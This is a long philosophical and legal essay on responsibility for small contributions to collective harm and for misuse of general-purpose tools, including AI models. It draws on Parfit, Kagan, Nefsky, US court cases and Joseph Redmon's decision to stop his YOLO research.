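In 1975 Jonathan Glover described a hundred bandits who raid a village and each eat one tribesman's lunch. A week later they return hungry, but have qualms about robbing the same people twice. As Futility Closet's *Bean Counting* (2013) retells it, they notice that each lunch consists of a hundred beans, and that nobody can detect the pleasure of eating one bean. So each bandit takes a single bean from every plate. The villagers lose their lunches again, yet no bandit has noticeably harmed any of them.

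Glover thinks the bandits have done as much harm as before. Under his principle of divisibility, which Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021) summarises, we should count a tiny contribution to this kind of harm as a fraction of a detectable harm, not as zero. The bandits eat 10,000 beans in total, so each has taken a hundred, or one lunch. Glover treats elections differently because they have a sharp threshold. Once a candidate has enough votes to win, further votes change nothing, and he holds that an act that truly changes nothing is not wrong.

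In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) tells a similar story about torture. In the Bad Old Days, each of a thousand torturers has one victim and turns a switch on that victim's machine a thousand times. The victim can't feel the difference that any single turn makes, but by the end he is in severe pain. The torturers then change their method, and each presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. Every victim still gets a thousand turns and suffers as much as before, but no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse. Parfit calls them the Harmless Torturers and holds that each acts just as wrongly as he did in the Bad Old Days.

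One way to explain why is to add up the effects. A torturer who adds a thousandth of the total pain to each of a thousand victims causes as much suffering as he did when he tortured one victim alone. This assumes that pain can get worse by an amount too small to notice. Parfit thinks it can, because a person can mind a pain slightly more without being aware of the change. People who think a pain is only as bad as it feels will disagree, but they have to explain how a thousand turns of the switch can add up to agony if no single turn makes the pain worse.

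### What people do together

Parfit also offers a principle that doesn't depend on imperceptible pain. It applies when people will suffer if enough members of a group act in a certain way, and will suffer most if all of them do. A member who knows this, and believes that enough of the others will act that way, does wrong by joining in, even if his own act harms no one.

Parfit tests the two explanations with a case in which only one torturer comes to work. The victims are already in about as much pain, from natural causes, as five hundred turns would produce. The Single Torturer presses his button once, with exactly the effect of the five hundred and first turn on an ordinary day. If the adding-up explanation is right, he acts as wrongly as the Harmless Torturers do. Parfit is inclined to agree, but he knows many people who think the Single Torturer does nothing wrong, so he prefers the group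 principle as the less controversial explanation.

To apply the principle, we need to know who is in the group. Parfit defines it as the smallest set of people such that the harm would not have happened if they had all acted differently. This excludes irrelevant people, such as Fred Astaire in one of Parfit's examples. But the definition doesn't pick out one group when more people act than the outcome requires. Suppose four people standing on a platform are enough to save a hundred trapped miners, and five stand on it. Each of the five can say that the others would have managed without her, and there is no single smallest group that saved the miners. A large AI team probably raises the same problem, since many different sets of people could have stopped the model by leaving. Parfit responds by looking at what each person had reason to believe when she acted.

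He soon changed his mind about the principle. In *What We Together Do*, an unfinished draft, Parfit (1988) wrote "I now believe that the mistake was mine" and argued that we never need to appeal to what groups do. He imagines a torturer's nephew who visits on a holiday and gets a chance to press the button. The machines are already half primed, and his uncle says lightning did it. If other torturers actually did it, the effect on the victims is the same, and Parfit can't see why the moral objection should differ. He also found that he could define the group only by counting the people whose acts had real but imperceptible effects, so he was relying on the effects of single acts anyway.

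In the draft, Parfit still finds thinking about groups useful in practice. A driver in Los Angeles who fails to repair the purifier on his exhaust may feel no sympathy for people he harms so slightly. He may take the matter more seriously if he reminds himself that he and drivers like him are together making a whole city's air worse. Parfit also suggests imagining the same total harm falling on one person.

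### A small chance of a large effect

Shelly Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, also judges acts one at a time, but he does not assume that pain can get imperceptibly worse. He argues that many acts that seem to make no difference have a small chance of making a very large one.

His main example is buying a factory-farmed chicken. The butcher doesn't order another bird every time he sells one. Suppose he orders a crate of 25 whenever he has sold 25. A customer who knows nothing about the day's sales has a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 more chickens to suffer. To find the expected effect of her purchase, we multiply each possible effect by its probability and add the results, which gives one chicken. If T is the number of sales that triggers an order and also the number of chickens in the order, then

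expected effect = (1 ÷ T) × T = 1

The customer therefore doesn't need to know how big the crates are.

Kagan adds the correction that a purchase makes a difference only when the day's total is an exact multiple of 25. If customers buy 67 chickens in a day, the butcher orders two crates, as he would have after selling 66, so nobody makes a difference that day, including the person who bought the fiftieth chicken. If customers buy exactly 50, every one of them makes a difference, because 49 sales would have led to only one crate. The chance that the total is a multiple of 25 is still 1 in 25.

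Parfit argues that even such small chances are worth considering. He imagines nuclear engineers who ignore any risk of one in a million. A reactor has many components, each of which could fail on any day, so ignoring these risks would fairly soon lead to a catastrophe.

The torturers are a harder case for Kagan, because no single switch seems to trigger anything. He responds that a series of imperceptible steps from comfort to agony is impossible. If the victim were asked after each switch whether he was in pain, he would say no at the start and yes after the thousandth switch, so his answer must change somewhere. Kagan argues that the victim must have perceived a difference at that step. If so, some switches trigger a noticeable increase in pain, and a torturer who doesn't know which ones can't assume that his is harmless.

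In a 2012 reply to Kagan, the philosopher Julia Nefsky denies that a change in the victim's answer has to mark a change in feeling. The term "in pain" has no sharp boundary, so the victim must start saying yes somewhere and could as easily have started one switch earlier. Similarly, a person looking along a row of paint samples from red to orange will stop calling them red at some point, even if no two neighbouring samples look different to her. Nefsky's objection to the argument from answers seems right, but it doesn't establish that purely imperceptible cases exist.

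### When there is slack in the system

Kagan accepts that a customer who somehow knew the day's total would be 67 would do no harm by buying a chicken. Mark Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, argues that ordinary knowledge often puts us close to that customer's position. Nefsky also doubts that expected effects give the right answer in every case with a threshold.

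Budolfson's example is Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts at the start of each month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. If he sells more than 18,000, he will print 25,000 the next month. By Kagan's reasoning, a customer who buys one shirt should expect to cause about one more to be printed. But one purchase changes the print run only if Richard sells exactly 18,001 shirts, and a customer who knows his sales record can see that he almost certainly won't. If the chance is one in a million, the expected effect is 5,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.005 of a shirt.

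Small contributions can still matter, but their expected effect depends on how much slack there is between what people do and the point at which something changes, and on how much the person knows about that slack. Budolfson also describes how factory farmers could deliberately produce so many surplus animals that no single purchase had any effect. Their customers would then have no reason, on this view, to stop buying, even though the farmers were causing more suffering than before. An AI company could likewise hire so many spare engineers that no one's departure made a difference, but it is hard to believe that this could clear everyone on the staff of responsibility.

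### Helping without making a difference

In *How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference* (2017), Nefsky argues that an act can help to bring about an outcome even if it has no chance of making a difference to it. Kagan and Budolfson both assume that it can't. She thinks an act can help if it plays a part in causing the outcome and is not superfluous. It is not superfluous if, when the person acts, the outcome could still fail to happen at least partly because too few people act that way.

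In one of Parfit's cases, a thousand wounded men lie thirsty in a desert, and a thousand people each have a pint of water to pour into a cart. The drivers will share the water equally among the men, so each pint gives each man an extra thousandth of a pint, which he may not notice. A person who adds her pint still helps to relieve the men's thirst if the cart might otherwise leave half empty. Once the cart is full, another pint will only make water run down a drain, so she has no reason to add it.

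A refusal to take part in something harmful can help in the same way, provided it is still possible, but not already certain, that enough people will refuse. A person therefore has a reason to refuse even if her own refusal doesn't decide the outcome. It is less clear how strong that reason is. If refusing would end her career without changing the outcome, she needs some way to weigh that loss against her reason to refuse, and she can no longer do so by how much difference she makes. It is also unclear how likely the others must be to refuse before their refusal counts as possible.

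### Blame for not caring enough

In a 2023 paper in the Journal of Ethics & Social Philosophy, Mattias Gunnemyr and Caroline Touborg propose that a person is to blame for an outcome if it was worse than some alternative, she cared less than she should have about what made it worse, and her lack of care caused the outcome.

They split causation into two conditions. A chain of events must connect her lack of care to the outcome, and her lack of care must have made the outcome more secure, meaning that more things would have had to be different to prevent it.

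Suppose Suzy throws a stone through an elderly couple's window to upset them, and Billy would have thrown one if she hadn't. As things were, the window would have survived only if both had cared more. If Suzy had cared, only Billy would have had to change. Her not caring therefore made the breakage more secure, and she is to blame for it. Billy isn't to blame for the broken window, because he walked away and no chain of events connects him to it. On this account, having a willing replacement does not excuse the person who does the work.

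Gunnemyr and Touborg apply the same reasoning to groups. Ann, Beth and Claire all paint their boats with a cheap toxic paint, and the ecosystem in their lake collapses. Two of them would have had to switch paints to save it, so the collapse is overdetermined, and Ann says that her own indifference didn't matter because Beth and Claire were indifferent too. She is treating their attitudes as fixed and only her own as open to change. Beth and Claire can each say the same, but the three defences are inconsistent, because each woman's attitude would have to be both fixed and open. If we treat all three attitudes as open, Ann's indifference made the collapse more secure, because two people had to change to save the lake instead of one. The same is true of Beth's and Claire's indifference, so all three are to blame.

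This is a good answer to Ann, and it doesn't require the three women to form a group with a shared plan. But Gunnemyr and Touborg deliberately leave aside how much blame each person deserves, which someone in a team of thousands is likely to ask. They also limit blame to the outcomes a person failed to care about. If the shock of the broken window gives the elderly husband a fatal heart attack, Suzy is not to blame for his death if she cared properly about whether he lived. Likewise, a researcher who was careless about error rates might not be to blame for political arrests if she cared about those as much as she should have.

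### Dividing responsibility between a user and two researchers

Some people would prefer to calculate each party's share of responsibility. Suppose a user needs a capability to do something harmful, and either of two researchers, A and B, could supply it alone. The simple counterfactual test removes one party at a time, and that party scores 1 if the harm no longer happens and 0 if it still does. The user scores 1. A scores 0 because B still supplies the capability, and B scores 0 for the same reason.

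The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation, takes more situations into account. Suppose the three parties arrive one at a time, which they can do in six orders. The harm becomes possible once the user and at least one researcher are present, and whoever completes that combination scores 1.

| Order of arrival | User adds | A adds | B adds |
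|---|---|---|---|
| User, A, B | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| User, B, A | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A, user, B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B, user, A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A, B, user | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B, A, user | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 4/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

The Shapley value measures how much an outcome depends on a party by averaging the effect that party adds over every order in which the parties could join, with each order counted equally. This corrects a fault in the simple test, which gives A and B no share even though the user needed at least one of them.

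The shares alone don't measure blame, because they are calculated only from what each combination of people can bring about. They are the same whether A knew about the user's plans or the user had deceived her. They also don't depend on whose work the user chose. If A supplied the capability and B could have but didn't, each still gets 1/6.

The researchers' shares also shrink as more of them become able to help. With n researchers who could each supply the capability alone, the user's share is n/(n + 1) and each researcher's is 1/(n(n + 1)). With a hundred researchers, the user gets 100/101 and each researcher gets 1/10,100, so all hundred together get less than one per cent. As a measure of blame, the Shapley value would have the same fault as Lepora and Goodin's centrality, which fell as the queue for a job grew. Parfit rejects the idea that there is a fixed quantity of blame to divide.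 Two people who each fire a fatal shot at the same victim don't each deserve only half a murderer's blame.

People also can't use the shares to decide what to do. Kagan considers five people who save 25 lives when four of them would have been enough. Each person's share is five lives under an equal division, and also under the Shapley value, because the five are interchangeable. Someone who relied on that figure might join the other four instead of saving a different person who would otherwise die. That would be a mistake, because the other four would have saved the 25 without her.

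Psychologists have tried a measure of responsibility in which people's scores can add up to more than 1. *A Difference-Making Framework for Intuitive Judgments of Responsibility*, by Lagnado and Gerstenberg, uses the formula 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of changes that would have made the person's act decisive. If A and B both supply the capability, A's act becomes decisive once we remove B's, so N is 1 and A scores ½. B also scores ½. The user's act is already decisive, so the user scores 1, and the total is 2. The formula covers only a person's causal part in what happened, and Lagnado and Gerstenberg combine it with how important the person's contribution seemed beforehand.

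The order in which events actually happen can also affect how people think about blame. *Attributing Responsibility* (Gerstenberg and Lagnado, 2013) describes an earlier experiment about two men who would each win $1,000 if their coins landed the same way up. Jones tosses heads, and then Cooper tosses tails. When asked who would blame the other more, 92 per cent of participants said Jones would blame Cooper, though neither man could control his coin. The Shapley value treats the men alike because it averages over both possible orders.

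### One contributor among thousands

Suppose the researcher is one of 4,000 people who contribute to the model that the repressive state uses, and 3,000 would have been enough to build it. She knows about the state's plans. Does she have a reason to leave, whatever her colleagues do?

On the adding-up view of Glover and the later Parfit, whether she has a reason of her own to stop depends on whether her work makes the model any better. If each contributor makes it slightly more accurate, and every gain in accuracy leads to more arrests, she has such a reason, like a bandit who takes one bean from every plate. But if the extra thousand people add nothing, her work makes no difference, like a pint of water poured into a cart that is already full.

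On Kagan's view, her reason to leave would depend on what she knows. Suppose the state will buy the model only if its accuracy passes a certain threshold, and will then jail 4,000 protesters. If there is a 1 in 4,000 chance that her work gets the model past the threshold, its expected effect is one more person in jail, which is a serious reason to leave. If she knows that last year's version already passed by a wide margin, she is in the position of Richard's customer, and the expected effect is close to zero.

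On Nefsky's account, she has a reason to leave even if she is very unlikely to make the difference, as long as enough of her colleagues might leave too. If 3,500 of them are certain to stay, her departure can't help to stop the model, and she no longer has that reason.

Stopping the model would now take 1,001 people leaving, but if she left, it would take only another 1,000. So on Gunnemyr and Touborg's account, if she stays because she doesn't care enough about the protesters, and her work goes into the model, she is to blame for what happens to them, however many others are too. This doesn't settle whether she should resign, since someone who cared enough might stay and argue against the sale. Lagnado and Gerstenberg's formula gives her a causal score of 1/1,001, because her departure would be decisive only if 1,000 others had already left.

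When her departure alone would achieve nothing, she may still have a reason to act with the others. Her leaving alone could even do harm, if the model became worse at telling faces apart and the police jailed more people who were never at the protest. Parfit discusses cases like this, in which one person who aims alone at the best outcome makes things worse, although everyone aiming at it together would succeed. He had said in *Reasons and Persons* that, besides doing the best she can on her own, a person should ask whether she belongs to a group that could do better. If she could persuade the group to do it, she ought to. Here the researcher would have to persuade a thousand colleagues to leave with her.

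## Video recorders, language models and the defence that a tool has many uses

People who make general tools can argue in their defence that the tool has many uses, most of them harmless. Neither George nor Parfit's torturers could argue this. American judges have examined this defence for more than forty years, mostly in copyright disputes, and the leading case concerns a video recorder.

### What the Supreme Court has decided

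In 1976 Universal City Studios and Disney sued Sony over the Betamax, a machine for taping television programmes at home. They argued that Sony was liable for its customers' illegal copying because it had sold them the machines knowing that some would use them that way. In Sony v. Universal (1984), the US Supreme Court disagreed by five votes to four. It borrowed a rule from patent law and held that a company may sell copying equipment that is "capable of substantial noninfringing uses". The Betamax qualified because most owners taped programmes to watch once at a more convenient time, which the Court considered lawful.

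The patent rule rests on an inference about purpose. Someone who sells a part that fits only a patented machine presumably wants the buyers to infringe the patent. If the part also fits a hundred ordinary machines, we can't infer from the sale what the seller wants. So the judgment supports the moral claim that selling a general tool is not evidence of a shared purpose with the people who misuse it. It gives much less support to the claim that the seller didn't know about the misuse, since Sony can hardly have been surprised that some customers built up libraries of taped films. The Court also reasoned, separately from the question of Sony's innocence, that film studios should not control the sale of a machine that other people had legitimate uses for.

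In MGM v. Grokster (2005), the defendants gave away software that let people swap files directly. Some of the files were lawful to share, but a statistician working for the copyright owners found that nearly 90 per cent of those available were copyrighted works. The Court held unanimously that a company is liable if it distributes a product "with the object of promoting its use to infringe copyright", however many lawful uses the product has. It inferred this object from the companies' conduct. They had courted former users of Napster, an earlier file-sharing service notorious for piracy, and had made no effort to filter out copyrighted files. They also earned more from advertising when people used the software more. The Court added that the lack of filters would not have been enough without other evidence of intent.

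Two companies could therefore give away identical programs, and only the one that promoted piracy would be liable. Lepora and Goodin would also blame that company more, because it shares the wrongdoers' purpose. But a company that also wants its program used for piracy and never puts this in writing is no better morally, even though it is less likely to be held liable.

Twitter v. Taamneh (2023) concerned a much graver wrong, the killing of 39 people by an Islamic State gunman at an Istanbul nightclub on New Year's Day 2017. Relatives of one victim sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a statute on knowingly giving substantial assistance to terrorists. They said the companies knew the group was recruiting and raising money on their platforms, and that the companies' algorithms recommended its posts. The Court unanimously held that this was not aiding and abetting, which requires consciously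 and culpably taking part in a wrong so as to help it succeed. The companies had treated the group's supporters like their billion or more other users, and the relatives had not connected the services to this attack. The Court left open a different result if a supplier does business in an unusual way or sells something especially dangerous, and cited a mail-order drug company that had sent a doctor far more morphine than normal.

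The Court applied similar principles to guns in Smith & Wesson v. Mexico (2025). Mexico had sued seven American gun manufacturers, alleging that they knowingly supplied dealers who sold to traffickers. The manufacturers sold to wholesalers, and Mexico did not identify particular illegal sales that they had helped with. All nine justices ruled against Mexico. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that a manufacturer does not become an accomplice merely because it fails to stop independent shops from breaking the law (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy, *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson*, 2025). The ruling does not settle the moral question, because a manufacturer that suspects some dealers are crooked might be able to find out which ones, and Lepora and Goodin treat culpable ignorance as a substitute for knowledge.

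Cox v. Sony, which the Supreme Court decided on 25 March 2026, is the hardest of these cases for anyone who thinks that knowing about misuse is enough to make a provider responsible. Cox provides internet access to millions of customers, and copyright owners had repeatedly told it which accounts were sharing music illegally. One of those owners was Sony, which had won the 1984 case as a manufacturer of video recorders. *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (Ochoa, 2026) explains that a jury had awarded the owners $1 billion, but the Supreme Court held that Cox was not liable. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), contributory infringement requires intent, which a copyright owner can show only if the provider induced the infringement or tailored its service to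 it.

All nine justices agreed that Cox should win, but Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, relied on the law of aiding and abetting instead of the majority's reasoning. Knobbe Martens' *The Supreme Court Reins In ISP Copyright Liability* suggests that the decision may also affect generative AI services. If so, a company whose users infringe copyright with its model would have a strong defence to a claim of contributory infringement, provided it had neither encouraged the infringement nor tailored the model to it.

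The Court in Cox was deciding who pays damages under copyright law, and its ruling should not be read as a moral rule. If someone had shown the company that a customer was using his connection to arrange kidnappings, hardly anyone would think that it had only to avoid encouraging him. Disconnecting an account over some pirated songs is harder to justify, because it also punishes everyone else in the household. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) distinguishes legal liability, moral responsibility, a person's causal part in an outcome and the duties of her role. The judgments settle only legal liability. They also put much more weight on purpose than Lepora and Goodin do, for whom a knowing contribution is enough to give someone a case to answer.

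### Why other uses should count at all

The doctor who sold a prescription so that a wife could keep her husband asleep would persuade nobody by saying that the same drug helps thousands of people with insomnia. In *Moral and Legal Responsibility for General-Purpose Technologies*, James Grimmelmann and David Gray Widder raise a similar puzzle about the companies that provide generative AI. People excuse these companies by saying that the technology is general-purpose, but it is not obvious why its other uses should override the harmful ones. Grimmelmann and Widder identify six factors that explain when the appeal to generality is persuasive, and use them to analyse generative AI.

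The doctor's case suggests part of an answer. He knew what this patient wanted the drug for, whereas a manufacturer who sells to everyone usually doesn't know what a given customer wants the product for. On this view, suppliers are excused because they neither knew nor shared the user's purpose, and a tool's generality is only evidence of that. The excuse fails when the evidence is misleading, as it was with Grokster.

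Another consideration in the court cases and other writing on general tools is whether the supplier can prevent the harmful uses without also preventing the good ones. Sony could not easily have sold a recorder that taped only what the law allowed. A company that runs a language model on its own computers can refuse one request and answer the next, although users often find wordings that get past the refusals. A researcher who publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, gives up even that control over downloaded copies.

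The Supreme Court also noted in 1984 that Sony's only contact with its customers was at the moment of sale. A company that hosts a language model has much more contact with its users, because its computers produce every answer. It is more directly involved in each misuse than Sony was, and it has more chances to notice one.

A video recorder also copies every programme equally well. In *The Files are in the Computer*, A. Feder Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that a generative model is different because it is better at producing some outputs than others. Their essay is about models that have memorised parts of their training data, and they point out that how much a model memorises depends on its developers' choices. The same seems true of other abilities. A company that trains a model heavily on working computer attacks has less right to call it a neutral tool than a company whose model picked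 up a little about them from general training data.

One reason for the defence is that making suppliers responsible for every use could give them too much control over their customers. American courts once held that a railway could not refuse to carry a passenger just because its staff believed he was on his way to commit an offence. A post on The Volokh Conspiracy explains that if telephone companies had to answer for what their customers did, they would gain a power to censor them that they ought not to have. This reason carries less weight for the companies that run the main language models, because they already decide which requests their models will refuse and so can't claim to lack this power.

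Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, gives a different reason in a passage quoted by Willison (2024). He says the creator of a model can't guarantee that nobody will misuse it, just as the developer of a web browser, calculator or word processor can't. He argues that if creators were liable, only big companies with well-funded legal teams could afford to make general tools, so he would regulate high-risk applications instead. This is a serious argument about law, and it matters to academics and small groups who release their work openly. But it doesn't show that they are blameless, because we can think a person acted badly and still oppose a law that would let others sue her.

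A calculator is also a poor comparison for a language model because the worst misuse of a language model could do more harm. Liability under the rule in Sony v. Universal depends on whether the lawful uses are substantial, not on how bad the unlawful ones are. That may be tolerable when the harm is lost royalties, but it would be a strange way to judge a model that helps millions of people write letters and helps one of them make a poison.

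### What a developer could have foreseen

Daniel Trusilo and David Danks propose a stricter test in *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility*. They hold that developers of AI systems are morally responsible for reasonably foreseeable uses, whether or not they intended them. They imagine a machine that kills a random person whenever somebody takes ten breaths in exactly 50.17 seconds. A man who has never heard of the machine and happens to breathe at that rate causes a death but is not responsible for it. But if he throws a rock at someone's head, he can't escape responsibility by refusing to think about where it will land, because he could have foreseen it.

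Trusilo and Danks apply this to civilian AI that people use in conflicts. One of their examples is Palantir's battlefield assistant, which the company demonstrated with an adapted version of an openly available language model from the research group EleutherAI. They found no evidence that the model's developers had designed it for war. But they call AI "omni-use" because people can apply it in almost any field, and they say this is so widely recognised that developers can reasonably foresee military uses. Developers therefore bear some responsibility for those uses unless they take steps to make them less likely.

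Trusilo and Danks raise the objection that nobody blames a hammer manufacturer when a customer attacks someone with a hammer. The manufacturer can foresee such attacks, but can do almost nothing to prevent them without making the hammer less useful, and an attacker without a hammer would find another heavy object. Neither point is always true of AI. A developer is therefore to blame only if she could have foreseen the misuse, and blame also depends on what she could have done to prevent it and how much her work added to what the misuser could already do.

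The test also leaves open how specific the foresight must be. Take a researcher who releases a free program that turns recorded speech into text. If each person who downloads it has a probability p of using it for something terrible, independently of the others, and n people download it, then

chance of at least one terrible use = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each person who downloads a program has a one-in-a-million chance of putting it to a terrible use, the chance of at least one such use is about 0.1 per cent with a thousand downloads and about 86 per cent with two million. With two million downloads, the researcher can expect at least one terrible use, but she has no more reason to suspect any given user than she had with a thousand.

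A researcher can be to blame for a misuse without foreseeing the particular act, its culprit or its victim. Someone who drops bricks from a bridge onto a busy road is to blame if one kills a driver he had never heard of. But expecting that somebody will do something bad with her work isn't enough to make the researcher blameworthy, since a hammer manufacturer expects the same and isn't to blame on that basis.

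Blame requires only the more general of these two kinds of foresight, but the researcher must have been able to foresee the kind of misuse that took place in enough detail to do something about it. The thought that "someone may abuse this" is too vague to act on. If she foresees that armed groups may use her program to search intercepted phone calls, she can ask people who study such groups whether they have the recordings and what stops them from searching them now, and then decide whether to release the program, and in what form. Trusilo and Danks mention searching phone data as a military use of commercial AI, so foreseeing this would not take unusual imagination. Williams-Jones adds that researchers themselves shape which risks are foreseeable. A researcher who avoids asking such questions should not be able to use her ignorance as an excuse.

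The precautions that Trusilo and Danks recommend differ in how much they could excuse her. The first is to give the system to panels of novices and experts, such as college students and experienced military commanders, and measure how much it adds to what each group can do. The results could change what a developer releases. Trusilo and Danks also want developers to put hidden watermarks in a model's weights and outputs so that investigators can trace misuse to its source. A watermark may help to prevent the next misuse, but investigators read it only after the harm has happened, so it seems unlikely to relieve the developer of much responsibility for that harm. The last precaution is to monitor and report how people use the system, which is feasible for a hosted service but very difficult for a program that people run on their own computers.

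American law already has a doctrine that resembles this test. Negligence makes people liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they never intended it. The Supreme Court has protected suppliers who lacked intent in copyright and aiding-and-abetting cases, but lack of intent would not by itself protect them from a negligence claim. Ramakrishnan, in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, gives a qualified defence of negligence as the main basis of tort liability for developing and releasing foundation models, the large models that other developers adapt to their own purposes.

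Even in a negligence case, a court would probably examine the precautions a company took with a model but leave aside the large moral question of whether it was reasonable to train and deploy the model at all. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It?* compares this with a case about a driver who runs someone over in an SUV. The court asks whether he was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether he needed such a large vehicle or whether the trip was worth the risk to other people.

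### Whether benefits cancel the contribution

Suppose that the two million people who download the transcription program save about an hour each on lecture notes, minutes and subtitles. One download goes to a militia, which runs the program over thousands of hours of intercepted calls, learns where a schoolteacher who testified against it is hiding, and kills him. Do the program's benefits cancel the researcher's share of responsibility for his death?

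On the view that good uses offset bad ones, we add up the benefits and harms. The users save two million hours, or about 228 years. If the teacher would have lived another 40 years, the benefits far outweigh the harm, and the researcher bears no responsibility.

Anyone who accepted Glover's argument about the beans will find it hard to dismiss an hour as too small to count. But showing that small benefits add up doesn't show that enough of them can outweigh a death. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon imagined a technician, Jones, trapped under equipment in a television station and receiving painful electric shocks. His colleagues can free him at once only by interrupting a World Cup match that many people are watching. Scanlon thinks they should interrupt it, however many people are watching, because no single viewer would lose anything comparable.

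The researcher could reply that she exposed many people to a tiny risk in return for a benefit, as people do when they build a road, and never faced a choice between her users and this teacher. That is a fair point and the best case for offsetting. But it works better for roads, because most people at risk from traffic also travel, while someone hiding from a militia may never have a lecture to transcribe.

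Even someone willing to add up all the benefits and harms should not accept the defence as it stands. A positive total shows that releasing the program was better than not releasing it, but the researcher may have had other options. Suppose she could have offered the program only as a hosted service, whose staff investigated unusually large jobs, and that this would have stopped the militia. Suppose also that 100,000 people with poor internet connections could not have used it. Together they would have lost 100,000 hours, or about 11 years, but a man with 40 years left would have been saved. On a consequentialist view, she should therefore have chosen the hosted service.

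On Lepora and Goodin's account, the hours that other people saved may justify the release, but they do not reduce the researcher's contribution to the killing. Lepora and Goodin's formula has a factor for the badness of the wrong but none for the good that the same act does elsewhere. Like the aid agencies in the Rwandan camps, the researcher may have been right to act as she did and still have contributed to a wrong.

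Even if she was right to release the program, her complicity affects what she should do when she learns about the killing. If the benefits had cancelled her contribution, she could carry on as before because the total was still positive. But if they only justified it, she has still helped to bring about a man's death, which gives her a particular reason to find out how the militia used her program and whether she can make such use harder. She also owes his family an honest account if they ask for one.

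How much blame she deserves depends on how she made the decision. If she considered that armed groups might use the program, took reasonable precautions and released it because it would help so many people, she deserves little or none. If she should have considered this but didn't, the two million hours are a much weaker defence, because they can't have been her reason for accepting a risk she hadn't considered.

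## The YOLO object detector, whose author stopped his research

Joseph Redmon faced a real case similar to that of the imaginary researcher with the transcription program. He was the first author of YOLO (You Only Look Once), a free program that finds and labels the objects in an image. Redmon learned that the US Army was using his work to help drones track targets, and he later stopped doing research in computer vision, the branch of AI that deals with images. Other people continued developing YOLO, so we can check the claim that someone else would do the work anyway against what happened.

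### How YOLO finds objects

Many earlier detectors first picked out regions of an image that might contain an object, and then classified each region. The first YOLO, which Redmon and three colleagues published in 2015, does both jobs in one pass through a single neural network. *YOLO26* (2025), a comparison of the versions up to that year, lists it as the first detector to do so.

Redmon and Farhadi (2018), in *YOLOv3*, describe the third version. The network divides the image into a grid and proposes three boxes for each cell. For every box it calculates four numbers that fix the box's position and size, one score for whether the box contains an object at all, and 80 scores for the kind of object. A grid with N cells on each side therefore gives

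N × N × 3 × (4 + 1 + 80) numbers

The network does this with coarse, medium and fine grids to find both large and small objects. For an image 416 pixels square, the grids have 13, 26 and 52 cells on each side, which makes 3 × (13² + 26² + 52²) = 10,647 boxes. The program then discards boxes with low scores and boxes that duplicate a better one. The 80 kinds of object come from a standard collection of labelled photographs and include people, trucks, cats and zebras.

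YOLOv3's main advantage was speed. It took 51 milliseconds per image, while RetinaNet, another detector with almost the same score on one measure of accuracy, took 198. With smaller images YOLOv3 took only 22 milliseconds, so it could process about 45 images a second, which is fast enough for live video.

Fast detection is useful for any task that requires reacting to camera footage in real time. A driverless car has to notice a pedestrian before reaching them, and a drone following a truck has to find it again in every frame. Developers can build a detector without knowing which of these uses it will serve. *YOLOv1 to YOLOv10* (2024) reviews the many ways people have adapted YOLO to farming. *Car Detection using Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2018) tested YOLOv3 on finding cars from a drone, eight months after YOLOv3's release. Both traffic planners and armies could use such a system.

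### Redmon's question and his decision

Redmon filled the YOLOv3 paper with jokes, but near the end he asked a serious question: "What are we going to do with these detectors now that we have them?" He wrote that many of the researchers in the field worked at Google and Facebook, and he expected those companies to use the technology to harvest personal information. He named the military as the other large funder, and disclosed in a footnote that the Office of Naval Research and Google funded him. He hoped that most people were using computer vision for things like counting zebras in a national park. But he said some were already putting it to questionable use, and researchers had a responsibility to at least consider the harm and think of ways to mitigate it.

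In a TEDx talk the same year, according to *Code No Evil*, he said he had been "horrified" to learn that the US Army was using his algorithms on battlefield drones.

By Lepora and Goodin's standard, Redmon needed a justification for releasing YOLOv3 in April 2018. He may not have known about the drones yet, but he clearly expected military uses, and he put all the code online anyway. He did not share the Army's purpose, and the good uses he mentioned were real. But the paper contains no suggestions for reducing the harm he was worried about, and he could do little once the code was public.

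Joseph Redmon announced in February 2020 that he had stopped doing computer vision research. NeurIPS had just told authors to add a section on the broader impact of their work. Synced's *YOLO Creator Joseph Redmon Stopped CV Research Due to Ethical Concerns* (2020) describes the discussion on Twitter. Roger Grosse, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, asked for an example of a paper that someone should decide not to submit because of its broader impact. Redmon replied that he had stopped his research because he "saw the impact my work was having". He said he had loved the work, but the military applications and privacy concerns had eventually become impossible to ignore.

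Synced reported the tweets on 24 February 2020 and dated them to the week before. The newsletter Import AI (2020) dates the announcement to 2019, which must be a mistake because NeurIPS had not announced the rule by then. Redmon had probably stopped some time before he said so, since he says in *The Real AI Alignment Problem* (Redmon, 2026) that he left AI research after YOLOv3.

Accounts also differ on how much he was condemning. *Code No Evil* has him saying that computer vision as a whole has "almost no upside and enormous downside risk", while Synced reports a similar remark about face recognition. Synced's version seems more likely because it fits better with the zebras and with what he did later.

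Grosse answered that predicting the effects of AI on society takes expertise, and that authors should leave it to specialists. Redmon thought it was a very bad argument to say that researchers needn't think about the impact of their work because doing so is hard and other people can do it for them. Kevin Zakka, a master's student at Stanford, suggested that Redmon could have used his standing in the field to raise awareness instead of leaving. Others suggested that he work only on something like medical imaging.

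### The versions that followed

Alexey Bochkovskiy, Chien-Yao Wang and Hong-Yuan Mark Liao published YOLOv4 about two months after Redmon's announcement. Several other groups then released their own versions.

| Version | Date | Made by |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv4 | April 2020 | Bochkovskiy, Wang and Liao |
| YOLOv5 | June 2020 | Ultralytics, a computer vision company |
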